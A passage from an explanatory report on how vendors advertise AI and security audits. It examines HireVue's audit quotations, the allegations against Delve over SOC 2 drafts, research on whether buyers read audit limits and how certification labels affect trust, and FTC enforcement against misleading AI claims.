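| Analysis of applicants' faces | Absent from new models, and due to leave older ones at their annual review | Removed from "all of its new assessments" |

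ORCAA is partly to blame for the quotation. "Work as advertised" compares a product with its own advertisements, so the phrase means little unless the reader knows which advertisements, and a marketing team can easily lift it. ORCAA could have made it harder to misuse by putting the limits in the same sentence, for instance by naming the product and the month. ORCAA made a stronger claim in another finding, writing that HireVue "ensures that every assessment complies" with the main legal standard on race, ethnicity, gender and age, although it had looked at only one use case and published no figures.

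The release was accurate about face analysis. HireVue said it had made the change "independently" of the audit, and it limited the claim to new assessments. In Fortune, Kahn omitted that limit and wrote that HireVue had stopped using facial expressions, although ORCAA had described the removal from older models as still under way a month earlier. But Kahn also reported what the release left out, including ORCAA's concerns about accents and short answers, and that only about 20% of HireVue's customers used the predictive scoring.

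The release directed readers to a page on HireVue's website for "access" to the report. Goodman and Tréhu noted that readers had to sign a nondisclosure agreement to get it. Someone who signed could have noticed the altered sentence but might not have been free to write about it. HireVue's website now hosts the eight-page description.

HireVue also did several things well. No law required the audit, and ORCAA gave the company credit for volunteering. HireVue said it made the scores less sensitive to an applicant's exact words, gave students free practice assessments and explained its games better. Dropping face analysis was probably the biggest improvement, though HireVue began doing so before the audit. Lindsey Zuloaga, the company's chief data scientist, told Kahn that in most cases nonverbal data had contributed only about 0.25% of a model's predictive power. Kahn thought the audit might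 have been partly damage control, but that other companies should follow HireVue's example.

### The Landers audit

Richard Landers, an academic psychologist who also works as a consultant, conducted HireVue's other audit. He assessed whether the company's methods met the standards of industrial-organizational psychology, the field that studies how to select and manage workers. According to HireVue's *IO Psychology Audit Executive Summary* (2020), Landers found that the company generally "reaches or exceeds industry standards" and saw no weakness that critically undermined its approach.

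HireVue (2021) announced this the following April under the headline "Independent audit affirms the scientific foundation of Hirevue assessments". It quoted the overall verdict word for word, but a second quotation, about how HireVue works out which skills a job needs, does not match the summary. Landers had written that this process produced "trustworthy content-related validation evidence on a client-by-client basis", meaning evidence that a test covers the skills a particular job requires. In HireVue's version, the process results in trustworthy evidence "and subsequent hiring decisions".

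Those last four words are not in the summary. HireVue may have taken them from another version of the report, and Landers did call the process a strong foundation for later decisions. But the longer quotation extends Landers's praise for how HireVue studies jobs to the choice of whom to hire, which the audit did not cover.

HireVue also wrote that Landers "spent considerable time" interviewing its scientists and reviewed close to 1,000 pages. According to the summary, Landers spent 9 hours in meetings and 9 hours reviewing material before drafting the report, and collected 983 pages. That works out to about 33 seconds per page, though the real figure is probably higher because some of the documents were presentations and Landers returned to the material while writing. Still, "considerable time" gives readers a different impression of the audit than "18 hours" would.

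The release left out every specific weakness that Landers identified:

- HireVue had no data on whether people would get similar scores if they played its emotional intelligence games twice.
- It had not compared Pulse, a game meant to measure impulse control, with any existing measure of impulse control.
- Its score for emotional stability seemed to be closer to a measure of extraversion.
- Many of its estimates of accuracy seemed to come from the same people whose data it had used to develop the scoring, which tends to make a test look better than it is.

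Landers also advised HireVue to test for adverse impact among each customer's own applicants. The pass rates in the technical report were based on a cut-off at the 34th percentile, which fails roughly the bottom third. An employer who interviews only the top tenth can learn little about its own adverse impact from pass rates at that cut-off, or at the median, which New York's formula uses.

HireVue's marketing team left these findings out of the release and instead included a section on "future research and product enhancements". Landers had mostly asked for better evidence, but the section's example of an improvement was a new feature that would blend interviews, conversational AI and chatbots into "an elegant assessment for applicants".

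Anyone who followed the link to the audit could find the weaknesses, and Landers did not think they changed the overall verdict. The release therefore reflected his opinion of the company fairly, but it was a poor guide for an employer deciding whether to use the emotional intelligence games, because it praised the whole product even though the evidence for the games was the weakest.

### What SOC 2 reports and ISO certificates cover

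HireVue's customers had a quotation to check, but vendors often advertise a standard report or certificate only by name, which doesn't show what it covers. When people worried that applicants' videos might leak, HireVue pointed to its SOC 2 report and other security certifications, and even ORCAA accepted them partly on trust because cybersecurity was not its expertise.

A SOC 2 report normally has five parts:

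1. The accounting firm gives its opinion.
2. The company's management asserts that its own account is accurate.
3. The company describes the system and its security measures.
4. The company lists its controls, which are specific safeguards such as deleting a customer's data when the contract ends. The accounting firm adds the tests it ran on them and the results.
5. The company may add other information, such as an explanation of why a control failed.

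A Type I report covers the design of the controls on a given date. A Type II report also covers whether the controls worked over a period, often several months.

The company being audited writes much of the SOC 2 report and decides which system it describes. The report on Sorter, the fictional CV-scoring tool, might cover only the servers that store applicants' CVs. The words "SOC 2 compliant" on a slide leave out the type of report, the period and system it covers, and any controls that failed their tests.

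An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate sounds more relevant to an AI product, so it is easier to misread. Suppose Sorter's maker earned one for the way its main development office manages AI. The company could truthfully write that the office's procedures for managing AI risk met the standard on a certain date. The slogan "Sorter: certified responsible AI" would suggest that someone had examined Sorter itself, and the hospital might reasonably conclude that the tool was safe to use on its applicants.

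Companies that help others obtain audit reports advertise them as a way to close sales. In June 2026, the compliance company Scytale ran billboards and an LED truck through New York's Tech Week (Constantin, 2026, *While tech week talks AI, Scytale is talking about what’s actually killing*). The ads were aimed at startups that had just been asked for SOC 2 by a prospective customer and didn't have it. According to a commentary in Corporate Compliance Insights, purchasing teams demand the report, sales teams race to get it, and once the vendor hands it over, "everyone breathes a little easier and moves on". If buyers only check that a report exists, startups have a strong incentive to choose whoever can supply one fastest.

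### The allegations against Delve

Delve sells software that helps businesses meet security and privacy standards, and it promised to make the process fast. Karun Kaushik and Selin Kocalar left MIT in 2023 to build the company. It joined the startup accelerator Y Combinator and reached a valuation of $300 million, according to *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026), a report in MIT's student newspaper, The Tech. Its customers included AI companies such as Lovable.

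In March 2026 an anonymous author who claimed to work for a former client of Delve accused the company of mass-producing SOC 2 reports (DeepDelver, 2026). The author alleged that Delve wrote the auditors' tests and conclusions itself, and that audit firms signed the reports with little or no checking. The evidence came from a leaked spreadsheet with links to hundreds of draft reports.

DeepDelver found the same sentence about security software in 493 of 494 SOC 2 drafts, and the same grammatical mistake in 492. The repetition alone might have an innocent explanation, since companies that adopt the same safeguards from the same template will describe them in the same words.

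The test results are harder to explain. In all 259 Type II drafts, the auditor concluded that four controls could not be tested because nothing had happened to trigger them. None of the companies had reported a security incident, made a significant change among key staff, or lost a customer. The fourth control was for having cyber insurance, but the conclusion beside it was that there had been no cyber incidents. The conclusion on security incidents was missing the same verb in every draft.

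A rough calculation shows how unlikely this would be if someone had checked each company. If each company had a 90% chance of getting through the period without a significant change among its key staff, the chance that all 259 would do so is 0.9^259, or about one in 700 billion. Even if each company's chance were 99%, the combined chance would be only about 7%, and this is for just one of the four controls.

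Some drafts contained the auditor's conclusions before the client had described its system. Others contained strings such as "sdfsd", which someone had typed into the spreadsheet, apparently to test a program that filled in the reports.

All of this concerns drafts, which cannot show whether the auditors did their own tests and changed the text before signing. DeepDelver alleged that they did not, and that over six months more than 99% of Delve's clients had used one of two audit firms, Accorp and Gradient. Accorp has publicly denied any affiliation with Delve, according to the website Development Corporate.

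Delve's software gave each client a "trust page", a web page that shows a company's security measures to its customers. DeepDelver, whose employer was a client, wrote that the page was complete before the client had done any of the work, and so before the audit. It listed a penetration test, in which hired experts try to break into a system, and data recovery exercises, neither of which had taken place. The page helped DeepDelver's employer close deals.

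Delve's low price should have been a warning. The company first asked $15,000 for SOC 2, then came down to $6,000 and offered to include ISO 27001, another security standard, and a 200-hour penetration test. Even if the whole fee went to the test, it would pay only $30 an hour and leave nothing for the auditors. As with the cheap pollution audits in Gujarat, it is hard to see how the fee could have paid for the promised work.

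DeepDelver said the employer had noticed red flags but assumed that Delve must be sound if well-known companies used it. The employer also adopted security policies that it knew were inaccurate, because nobody had time to rewrite them. By this account, at least one Delve customer was partly responsible for misleading its own customers.

### Delve's reply

In its *Response to Misleading Claims*, Delve denied that it conducted audits or issued reports. It said that licensed, independent auditors wrote the final opinions, and that customers could bring their own auditor or pick one from its network. Delve also said that overlapping language was to be expected when many companies used the same standard controls, and that the ready-made board minutes and policies were templates for customers to edit, like those other compliance platforms provide.

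The argument about overlap works for the descriptions of controls, but not for identical findings about what happened at 259 companies. Delve also said that customers received a draft report to edit, and that auditors "next" tested the controls and issued the final version. If the drafts already contained test results, somebody wrote them before the tests. The results may have been placeholders that the auditors were supposed to replace, and Delve could support this explanation by showing final reports that differed from the drafts.

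The company's tone changed in April, when Kaushik conceded in *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks* that Delve had grown quickly and "fell short of the standard we hold ourselves to". Delve was removing some audit firms from its network, offering customers free new audits, and halting all automation involved in audit work. Kaushik also said that an attacker had bought Delve's service under false pretenses, stolen data, and used it for a smear campaign with fabricated claims and cherry-picked screenshots.

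If that is true, DeepDelver is a hostile source who may have left out material favorable to Delve. But that hostility would not explain the text of the drafts. In a statement, Kaushik called the leaked file "our audit tracking spreadsheet", so the company does not seem to dispute where it came from. The Tech reported that Y Combinator has removed Delve from its directory, which Kocalar described as "parting ways".

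Delve said it had more than 1,700 customers, and many had shown their reports to their own customers. If the allegations are accurate, hundreds of companies may be relying on attestations that do not reflect real testing, according to IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026). One customer, the software company Scape, replied within a day in *Our response to the Delve compliance report* (2026), which said that its security controls "exist and operate independently of Delve". That may well be right, since a worthless audit does not make a company insecure, but the audit was supposed to give Scape's customers evidence beyond the company's own word.

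An outsider could catch the problem more easily in the HireVue quotations than in the Delve drafts. Anyone with HireVue's release and ORCAA's eight-page report can find the altered sentence in a few minutes. A buyer who read one Delve draft in full might have noticed a missing verb, but not that 258 other companies had the same results. SOC 2 reports are confidential, so buyers normally see them one at a time, and the repetition became obvious only when somebody compared hundreds of them. A large purchaser that collects reports from many suppliers could make the same comparison with its own files.

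### How the accounting profession has responded

The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), which sets the standards for SOC 2 work, sees a problem that goes beyond one company. Carl Mayes, its vice president for ethics and firm quality, said some audit firms were "leaning too heavily on third-party SOC platforms" without applying the judgment its standards require, according to the Journal of Accountancy article *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*. The AICPA has issued guidance on these risks for peer reviewers, the accountants who check other firms' work. The Journal of Accountancy reports that the AICPA has also proposed changes to the criteria auditors use for SOC 2.

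A firm in the peer review program must have a review once every three years, according to AICPA's *Peer Review Summary* (2025). Between reviews, a platform that promises compliance in days could send the firm hundreds of clients. Unlike buyers, reviewers can ask a firm for several clients' reports and look for identical test results.

In October 2026 the AICPA and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company launched an AI assurance certification, which gives companies another credential to advertise. *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the partners describe it as the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk from AI systems and agents. A review of AI systems themselves would fill a gap that SOC 2 leaves. But ORCAA took care to say that its own audit was not comprehensive, whereas a vendor that earns the new certificate will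 be able to quote that word from the certifiers' announcement.

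## Whether buyers read and understand the limits

A vendor that quotes the word "comprehensive" from an audit report will mislead few buyers if they read the report. An audit's limits protect a buyer only if the buyer gets the full report, opens it, understands what it leaves out, and takes that into account when deciding whether to buy. Researchers have mostly studied the third step, understanding, usually among students, investors and members of the public. No published study seems to have followed the people who buy AI tools for companies or public bodies through all four steps.

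### Getting the full report

Readers of HireVue's audit had to sign a nondisclosure agreement, SOC 2 reports are confidential, and students who searched as job seekers would found few of New York's bias audits. A buyer offering a large contract has more power to demand documents, but has to know which ones to ask for.

For *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (2024), Johnson, Silva and colleagues interviewed 19 employees of seven US cities about how their cities buy AI. The employees described vendors who left out basic information about their systems unless the city asked. One team bought a chatbot service without considering that it might give false answers, because the subject never arose in discussions with the vendor. A procurement specialist told the researchers, "I don't really know what the risks are to working with AI."

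Some purchases bypass anyone who might ask about an audit's limits. City employees can often buy cheap goods with a government payment card, and many AI tools are free or cost little enough to qualify. Cities also "piggyback" on contracts that another government has negotiated, often without adding their own terms. Even after a full tender, the cities could not use a paywalled tool until they signed a contract, which made it hard to test the vendor's claims first.

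The interviews covered AI purchasing in general and give little idea of what cities do with any audit reports they have. The sample also leans toward large cities. Employees of smaller cities were more likely to feel unprepared, so the typical US city is probably less prepared than the seven in the study.

### Opening it

Nobody seems to have published data on how often buyers open the audit reports they receive. The only evidence is anecdotal, mostly about SOC 2 and mostly from firms that sell related services.

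Compass IT Compliance's *What Are Buyers Actually Looking for in Your SOC 2 Type 2* says that most purchasing teams leave the report to a junior analyst, a software platform or an AI tool that scans it for particular signals. Security leaders on the buying side told the consultancy that they check four or five controls and watch how quickly the vendor answers a follow-up question. The security firm NCC Group writes in *Is a SOC 2 Report Enough to Assess a Third Party* that it has seen many organizations accept a SOC 2 attestation without requesting the full report. UpGuard, which sells software for assessing vendors, says that reviewers short of time sometimes skip two details, the scope and the exceptions (controls that failed their tests). Those details would show a hospital that an audit covered the wrong product.

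These firms earn money by helping companies produce or review reports, so they benefit from stories about careless readers. But they also watch buyers at work, and their accounts are similar.

Members of the public seem even less interested in the details. In Thinks Insight & Strategy's *Public Attitudes Towards AI Assurance* (2024), a study commissioned by the UK government, 35 people each took part in two focus groups. They assumed somebody tests products but had "little appetite for knowing the detail". Knowing that an AI product had a certificate was enough for most of them to trust it.

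### Why a buyer may choose not to read

Skipping the report can be reasonable for the employee even when it is bad for the employer. Suppose the hospital's purchasing officer would need three hours to read the 40-page report on Sorter, the fictional CV-scoring tool, and compare it with the hospital's plans. At $60 an hour, that costs $180. If reading the report has a 5% chance of preventing a $50,000 mistake, it saves the hospital $2,500 on average, so the hospital should want the officer to read it.

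But the officer receives none of the $2,500 and may have to delay a purchase that the human resources department wants finished. If the tool turns out to be biased, an officer who ticked the box for "Independent bias audit?" can show that the vendor met the requirement. An officer who had read the report and seen the ratio of 0.71 for Black women would have to explain why the hospital bought the tool anyway.

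How organizations measure their purchasing staff can make this worse. HITRUST, which sells a security certification that competes with SOC 2, advises risk teams not to judge their success by the percentage of vendors that supplied a report. The advice suggests that some teams do. In one city that Johnson and colleagues studied, ten employees scored each bid from 1 to 15 on criteria such as the project plan. In such a system, a limit stated in an audit report affects the result only if one of the criteria covers it.

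Buyers can also protect themselves by contract. A procurement specialist told Johnson and colleagues about negotiating whether the vendor would compensate the city for lawsuits alleging bias. Negotiating this may be a better use of the city's time than studying an audit, but it does nothing for the people the tool treats unfairly.

An AI model can now read a 40-page report in seconds for almost nothing, which removes most of the $180 cost but does not change the officer's incentives. Somebody still has to ask the model whether the audit covered nursing jobs and then act on the answer.

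### The expectation gap

Accountants have worried for decades about the "expectation gap", the difference between what people expect of an audit and what auditors do. *The audit expectation gap* (Quick, 2020) reviews dozens of surveys on the subject. In a 1994 survey of US investors by Epstein and Geiger, 47% wanted absolute assurance that accounts contained no material misstatements caused by error, and 71% wanted it for fraud. Financial auditors offer only reasonable assurance. But the survey asked investors what they wanted, and some may have known they were not getting it.

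It is tempting to blame the gap on ignorant readers. Porter's 1993 study in New Zealand asked people about 30 possible duties of auditors and divided the gap into three parts:

- Half came from duties that people could reasonably expect of auditors but that the rules did not require.
- Another 34% came from unreasonable expectations.
- The remaining 16% came from a belief that auditors were doing their existing duties badly.

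By this estimate, teaching readers what an audit covers would address only about a third of the problem. It is reasonable, for example, to expect a "bias audit" of a hiring tool to cover age, but New York's law does not require it. The proportions vary by country, and when Porter and Gowthorpe later compared New Zealand with the UK, unreasonable expectations were the main component in the UK. ACCA's *Closing the expectation gap in audit* (2019), a professional body's report based on a survey of 11,000 members of the public, also treats readers' lack of knowledge, auditors' poor performance and the need for audits to change as separate problems.

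Longer reports have had mixed results. In a 1991 UK study that Quick reviews, an expanded audit report changed how MBA students saw the audit, but it also raised their expectations about matters the report did not mention. A 1994 Australian study found that new wording closed some gaps and opened others, while a 1997 UK study found that a longer report narrowed the gap overall. If the 1991 result holds for AI audits, a detailed account of how the auditor tested Sorter for race and sex bias could make a buyer more confident that Sorter is also free of age and disability bias, which the auditor never examined.

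Readers do not always trust audits too much. In a 2006 Australian study of financial forecasts, auditors considered the forecasts more reliable than users did.

Business buyers have misunderstood technology audits too. Zeltser writes in *Understand the Reality of the SOC 2 Checkbox* that companies once relied on a report called SAS 70 for a purpose it wasn't designed for, and that the research firm Gartner called its widespread misuse "deceptive and harmful". Its replacement, SOC 2, uses criteria better suited to judging security, but the vendor still chooses the auditor and which system the report covers. In Germany, WIK's *Trust in data processing* identified 49 seals and certificates for IT products and services, and found that a small firm often cannot tell whether one meets its needs without doing its own research.

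### Whether readers can tell limited from reasonable assurance

AI vendors can buy audits that involve very different amounts of work, so it matters whether readers notice. Accountants have tested whether readers notice the difference between limited assurance, a lighter check, and reasonable assurance, a heavier one. The difference shows mainly in the report's wording. Accountants write that "nothing came to our attention" after the lighter check and give a positive opinion after the heavier one.

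That difference in phrasing is too subtle for most people. *Do Contrasting Statements Improve Users' Understanding of Different Assurance Levels* describes an experiment in which some reports also included "contrasting statements", which compare the report's evidence and level of assurance with those of the other kind of report. Without these statements, readers could not tell the two kinds apart. Current rules require the statements only in limited assurance reports, and when the experiment followed those rules, only the better-informed readers saw the difference. When both kinds of report included the statements, less informed readers saw it too.

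*Managing Expectations* (Bhaskar, Hales and colleagues, 2025) compared how MBA students, standing in for ordinary investors, and experienced auditors judged the same company's disclosure about water management. Some saw it with limited assurance, the weaker check, and others with reasonable assurance. The students had less confidence in the disclosure when the assurance was limited, but still more than the auditors had. With reasonable assurance, the two groups' confidence was about the same. The students therefore noticed the difference in assurance but did not lower their confidence enough.

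Bhaskar and colleagues treat the auditors' confidence as the correct amount. This is sensible because auditors know how much work each check involves, but nobody tested whether the disclosure was accurate. A grant from the accounting firm KPMG helped pay for the research, and the findings favor reasonable assurance, which takes accountants more work. Bhaskar and colleagues say they did not examine whether reasonable assurance is worth the cost.

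Both experiments gave people a report and asked them about it. A purchasing officer who sees only an auditor's logo on a slide has even less information, because the logo looks the same whatever the auditor did. The results also suggest that an easy way to improve an AI audit summary would be to state, beside the result, what a fuller audit would have included.

### What labels do to trust in AI

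Experiments on AI labels are closer to the situation of a buyer who sees a logo on a slide. Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023), in *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, used an existing Swiss label that summarizes 35 audit criteria under four headings: security, data protection, reliability and fair user interaction. They interviewed 12 people and surveyed 302 others, who matched the Swiss population by age and gender.

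Each person in the survey chose one high-stakes use of AI (diagnosing illness, hiring or approving loans) and one low-stakes use, such as recommending music. They rated both from 0 to 100, learned about the label, and then rated both again, assuming the AI had earned it.

| Average rating | Without the label | With the label |
|---|---|---|
| Trust, high-stakes use | 49 | 58 |
| Willingness to use, high-stakes use | 53 | 61 |
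| Trust, low-stakes use | 67 | 73 |
| Willingness to use, low-stakes use | 72 | 76 |

The increases are modest, and the study's design may exaggerate them. All participants rated the AI before and after hearing about the label, with no comparison group, so some may have raised their ratings because they thought they were expected to.

The interviews showed that people understood little of what they were trusting. Eleven of the 12 interviewees said that the label's definition of security covered what they had in mind, but only two said so of "fair user interaction", the heading that a buyer worried about biased hiring would look at first. Some also noticed that the label gave no measure of accuracy and warned that it could lead to "blind trust". In the survey, 81% preferred an AI with the label, although only 55% agreed that it addressed their concerns.

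Participants in the UK focus groups understood safety assurance by thinking of car safety tests, but they had no comparable example for fairness. Most of them struggled to see how software could treat job applicants unfairly.

de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Black Boxes*, used comparison groups. With Portuguese public funding, they ran three experiments, two of them about MyJob, a fictional system that decides which job applicants get an interview. The first two used 128 and 232 volunteers recruited largely through personal and social media contacts. A "trustworthy AI" label raised people's intention to use MyJob by 1.1 points on a seven-point scale in the first experiment and by 2.2 in the second. The third experiment recruited a more representative sample of 846 people in the UK and covered music recommendations as well as hiring. The effect there was only about half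 a point, and some of it may reflect suspicion of the alternative, because the comparison group read that its system "has not received a certification label".

In the second experiment, some people saw a label that also listed seven principles of trustworthy AI. They trusted MyJob more than people who saw the plain label, though the list didn't show how well the system had performed on any of the principles. A vendor could learn from this, as from the expanded audit reports, to add impressive headings to a slide without adding results.

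The third experiment also found that people who had seen a labeled system trusted an unlabeled one less. A company whose rival has a label therefore has a reason to get one quickly, as Sorter's maker did after losing deals to a competitor with an audit.

*In seal we trust* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024), a preregistered online study, found that seals generally did not change people's trust in an AI system, although trust was higher among those who trusted the institution behind the seal. Participants most wanted seals showing that someone had verified the system, but they understood those seals least. Another experiment, with 644 people, suggests that any effect may wear off. According to *Certified But Imperfect*, a summary of the study by the consultancy OwnYourAI, certificates raised trust and lowered vigilance at first, but the system's reliability mattered much more once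 people had used it. Experience is less likely to correct misplaced trust when a product's mistakes are hard to see, as a hiring tool's usually are.

Graded labels may be easier to interpret than a simple pass. Pfeuffer (2025), in *Instilling (Dis-)Trust in AI Products*, showed 102 people hypothetical smart fridges and voice assistants rated low, medium or high for data security and privacy. Their trust, and the premium they said they would pay, rose with the rating. But they treated unlabeled products like those rated medium. In Lizzeri's model of certification, buyers assume the worst of a seller with no certificate, which pushes sellers to get one. If real buyers assume that an unlabeled product is average, the maker of a poor one does better by leaving it unlabeled.

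Of these experiments, only the study that OwnYourAI summarizes tested whether people trusted good systems more than bad ones. In the others, the AI was imaginary, so it had no real quality to judge. Those experiments show that labels can raise trust, but not whether the added trust is deserved.

### Comfort without knowledge

In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting scholar Michael Power offers a broader explanation for such results. He describes an "explosion" of auditing in the UK and North America from the early 1980s, when audits spread to medicine, teaching, technology and the environment. Governments wanted organizations to account for themselves, and this political demand grew faster than auditors' ability to meet it.

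Power argues that auditors coped by checking an organization's internal controls instead of its work. It is easier to confirm that a hospital has a procedure for reviewing mistakes than to judge whether its doctors are any good. Organizations then learned to produce the records that auditors look for. The audit reassures outsiders that somebody is checking, largely regardless of what the auditor learned. When an audited organization fails, people usually respond by demanding more audits.

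An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, which covers management and not products, fits this account well. So does the trust page that, according to Delve's client, was complete before the client had done the work. *In checking, we trust*, Bogdanor's review of Power's book, summarizes Power's conclusion as that the growth of auditing is unlikely to bring more transparency or democracy, and calls this conclusion "difficult to quarrel with".

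Power (2024), in *Twenty-five years of the audit society*, lists three objections that critics raised to Power's argument: it relied too heavily on the UK, it tended to "sample on the dependent variable", and it had no theory of the mechanism that keeps the audit society going. The second objection is the most serious for anyone applying the argument to AI. It means that Power chose cases where auditing had spread and had the effects in question, and such cases cannot show how often audits work properly. Power says that an answer to the critics appeared more than 20 years later, in a model of how these effects persist and change.

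AI audits have a mixed enough record to justify the critics' caution. But the Northeastern team learned a lot about how pymetrics built its models, and the Gujarat experiment showed that changing auditors' incentives can make audits useful measurements when they had only been reassuring. Power's argument is more convincing as a warning about what buyers will accept than as a claim about what auditors can find out.

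### Buyers who ask harder questions

Some buyers question the reports they receive. In SecureWorld's *SOC 2 Reports*, a security practitioner describes looking up an audit firm in the AICPA's public records and finding that it had not passed a peer review in years. The practitioner also checks whether a report is out of date and whether it covers the vendor's own suppliers, such as the cloud company that stores the data. If a buyer in April 2025 has a report covering January to June 2024, the article advises asking for a "bridge letter" to explain the gap.

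eSecurity Planet's *SOC 2 Compliance Is Reshaping Enterprise Procurement* reports that many buyers still treat SOC 2 as a box to tick, but that leading organizations have begun to examine its scope and to distinguish Type I reports from Type II. According to this trade publication, a vendor without SOC 2 often faces a longer sale and more questions. That is a reason to get the report even if nobody studies it.

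Three of the seven cities in the study by Johnson and colleagues had set up separate reviews for AI purchases, which could also cover free and cheap tools. Some cities had adopted questions from a template by the GovAI Coalition, a network of local governments. The questions cover a system's training data, the conditions in which the vendor tested it, and the results. A companion contract lets the city monitor and audit the system itself. Some employees said their purchasing process had let them reject a worrying product or negotiate changes. In one city, the privacy staff asked vendors where their training data came from and whether people had consented to its use.

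These examples suggest that careful reading depends on having someone whose job is to do it. A privacy officer, who gets credit for finding a problem, has more reason to read the limits than a purchasing officer, who may get credit for closing the deal. An insurer would have an even stronger reason, because it pays if the tool causes a loss the policy covers.

Corporate buyers appear careful in surveys. For Sophos' *The Cybersecurity Trust Reality in 2026*, the research firm Vanson Bourne surveyed 5,000 IT and security decision-makers in 17 countries. Only 5% said that both they and their organization fully trusted their cybersecurity vendors, and respondents ranked verifiable evidence of a vendor's security among the things that mattered most. Sophos sells cybersecurity products and paid for the survey, which did not ask about AI audits. The answers are also self-reported, and a buyer who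 sincerely values evidence can still accept a certificate without opening the report.

There is better evidence that price affects purchases than that an audit's stated limits do. Several city employees told Johnson and colleagues that they had turned down AI systems for costing too much, but the study does not describe a city rejecting one because of the limits stated in an audit report.

### An experiment on reading limits

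Researchers could test this directly by giving real purchasing staff a realistic file on a hiring tool and recording what they do with it. The file would contain a sales slide, a one-page summary and the full audit report, and buyers would have to click to open each one. A random half of the buyers would get a report that covers the version of the tool and the jobs their employer has in mind. The rest would get the same file, except that the report would cover an older version and different jobs.

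The researchers could then log which buyers opened the report and how long each spent on the page that states its scope. After the buyers decided, the researchers would ask them whether the auditor had tested the version on offer. The main result would be the difference in purchases between the two groups.

That difference can be hard to detect because buyers can miss or ignore a mismatch at several stages. Suppose 80% of buyers choose the tool when the audit matches their needs. When it doesn't, half of these would-be buyers open the report, half of those notice the problem, and half of those refuse to buy. Only one would-be buyer in eight decides against buying, so purchases fall from 80% to 70%. The study would need about 290 buyers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that drop.

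A third group could see the mismatch stated plainly on the sales slide: "The auditor did not test version 4 or nursing jobs." If purchases fall sharply in this group but not among buyers who had to open the report, buyers care about the limit but were not finding it in the report. If purchases hardly fall even in this group, clearer disclosure will not help much, and the remedy has to come from purchasing rules or liability.

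The researchers could also vary the buyers' incentives, paying some for choosing a tool that suits the employer and others for completing the purchasing form. This would test whether people skip the report because it is hard to read or because nobody rewards them for reading it. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (2026) varies how much buyers in a simulated market for AI products learn about quality, then compares their choices with those of an ideal buyer who updates beliefs by Bayes' rule. An audit experiment could score buyers' understanding in a similar way, by asking them how likely a tool is to be good and comparing their answers with the correct figure.

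People who know researchers are watching will probably read more carefully than usual, so the experiment would tend to overstate how much buyers read at work. Services that host vendors' audit reports could help check this by counting how many customers open the report before signing and how many reach the page on scope.

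## What the law does about misleading claims based on audits

Even if buyers don't read an audit's limits, the law can hold someone responsible for the result. Sorter, the fictional CV-scoring tool, could lead to three kinds of claim in the United States. A regulator or a rival could take legal action against Sorter's maker over the headline "Independent audit finds no bias in Sorter". A nurse whom Sorter rejected could sue the hospital for discrimination, even if the hospital believed the headline. The hospital could also sue the auditor for a careless report, but that claim would be the hardest to win because the hospital never hired the auditor.

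### What a vendor must be able to prove

The FTC Act prohibits deceptive business practices. Under the FTC's policy statement (1983), a claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable customer and matters to the purchase, even if the vendor didn't intend to mislead anyone. When an advertisement targets a particular group, such as purchasing officers, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that group would understand it.

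Advertisers must also have evidence for their claims before the advertisement runs. If a company advertises that "tests prove" a claim, the FTC expects it to have at least that level of support. If the advertisement implies stronger support than it states, the company needs the stronger support. Other claims need a "reasonable basis". What counts as reasonable depends on the product, the type of claim, the harm if the claim is false, the benefit if it is true, the cost of getting evidence, and what experts would expect.

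An advertisement that cites an audit makes one claim about the product and another about the evidence. Preston, in *Description and Analysis of FTC Order Provisions Resulting From References in Advertising*, likewise distinguishes misrepresenting what a test proves from lacking a reasonable basis for a claim. Sorter's headline does both, because the auditor never concluded that the tool was free of bias and Sorter's maker had no good evidence that it was.

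The phrase "independently audited" on the slide is literally true, but a hospital could reasonably take it to mean that someone had tested the version on sale. Small print might not fix this. The FTC says accurate text may not correct a misleading headline, because reasonable people may read only the headline.

Only the FTC can enforce the FTC Act. A competitor can sue under another federal law, the Lanham Act, and courts have made it fairly easy to challenge advertisements that cite tests. In *Castrol v. Quaker State* (1992), a federal appeals court held that a competitor can win by showing that the cited tests do not establish the claim, without proving that the claim is false. Sorter's rival would therefore not have to show that Sorter is biased. A misled buyer cannot sue under the Lanham Act and has to rely on its contract or on state law.

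### IntelliVision and other FTC cases

In December 2024 the FTC applied these rules to IntelliVision, which sells facial recognition software for home security systems. The company had advertised one of the highest accuracy rates on the market and "zero gender or racial bias", a phrase that Quartz quoted from the complaint. It also said it had trained the software on millions of faces and that a photo could not fool the software.

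The FTC alleged that IntelliVision had used images of only about 100,000 people, generated variants of them by computer, and lacked adequate evidence for its claims about bias and photos. Biometric Update's *IntelliVision censured for misleading biometric accuracy and bias claims by FTC* adds that test results from NIST, the US standards agency, undermined the company's claims. NIST publishes its results for face recognition software, so a buyer could have checked the advertisement against an outside test. IntelliVision settled, and no court ruled on the allegations.

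The settlement bars IntelliVision from misrepresenting its software's accuracy, its performance across genders, ethnicities and skin tones, or its ability to detect fake faces. The company must base any claim about accuracy or lack of bias on "competent and reliable testing". The order became final in January 2025 and lasts 20 years, according to Faegre Drinker's *FTC Sends a Reminder to Facial Recognition Tech Companies*. It imposed no fine, but each later violation could cost up to $51,744. The FTC did not say in its announcement that the tester must be independent, so a sound in-house test might be enough.

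Commissioner Andrew Ferguson, who became the FTC's chairman the following month, wrote separately about the meaning of "bias". He did not accept that unequal error rates necessarily amount to bias, but he thought IntelliVision needed evidence for every reasonable meaning of the word because it had not said which one it intended. By that reasoning, a vendor whose audit covers only sex and race takes a risk when it advertises "no bias" without qualification.

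The FTC had brought a similar case a week earlier over Evolv's claims about its AI weapons scanners, and two more followed in 2025. In January, accessiBe agreed to pay $1 million over claims that its AI tool could make any website comply with an accessibility standard. In April, the FTC challenged Workado, which had advertised an AI-text detector as 98% accurate. The FTC alleged that Workado had built the detector for academic writing, and that independent testing found it only 53% accurate on general text. A company makes much the same mistake if it uses an audit of customer-service applicants to sell a tool for hiring nurses.

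### The FTC's inquiry into Anthropic and OpenAI

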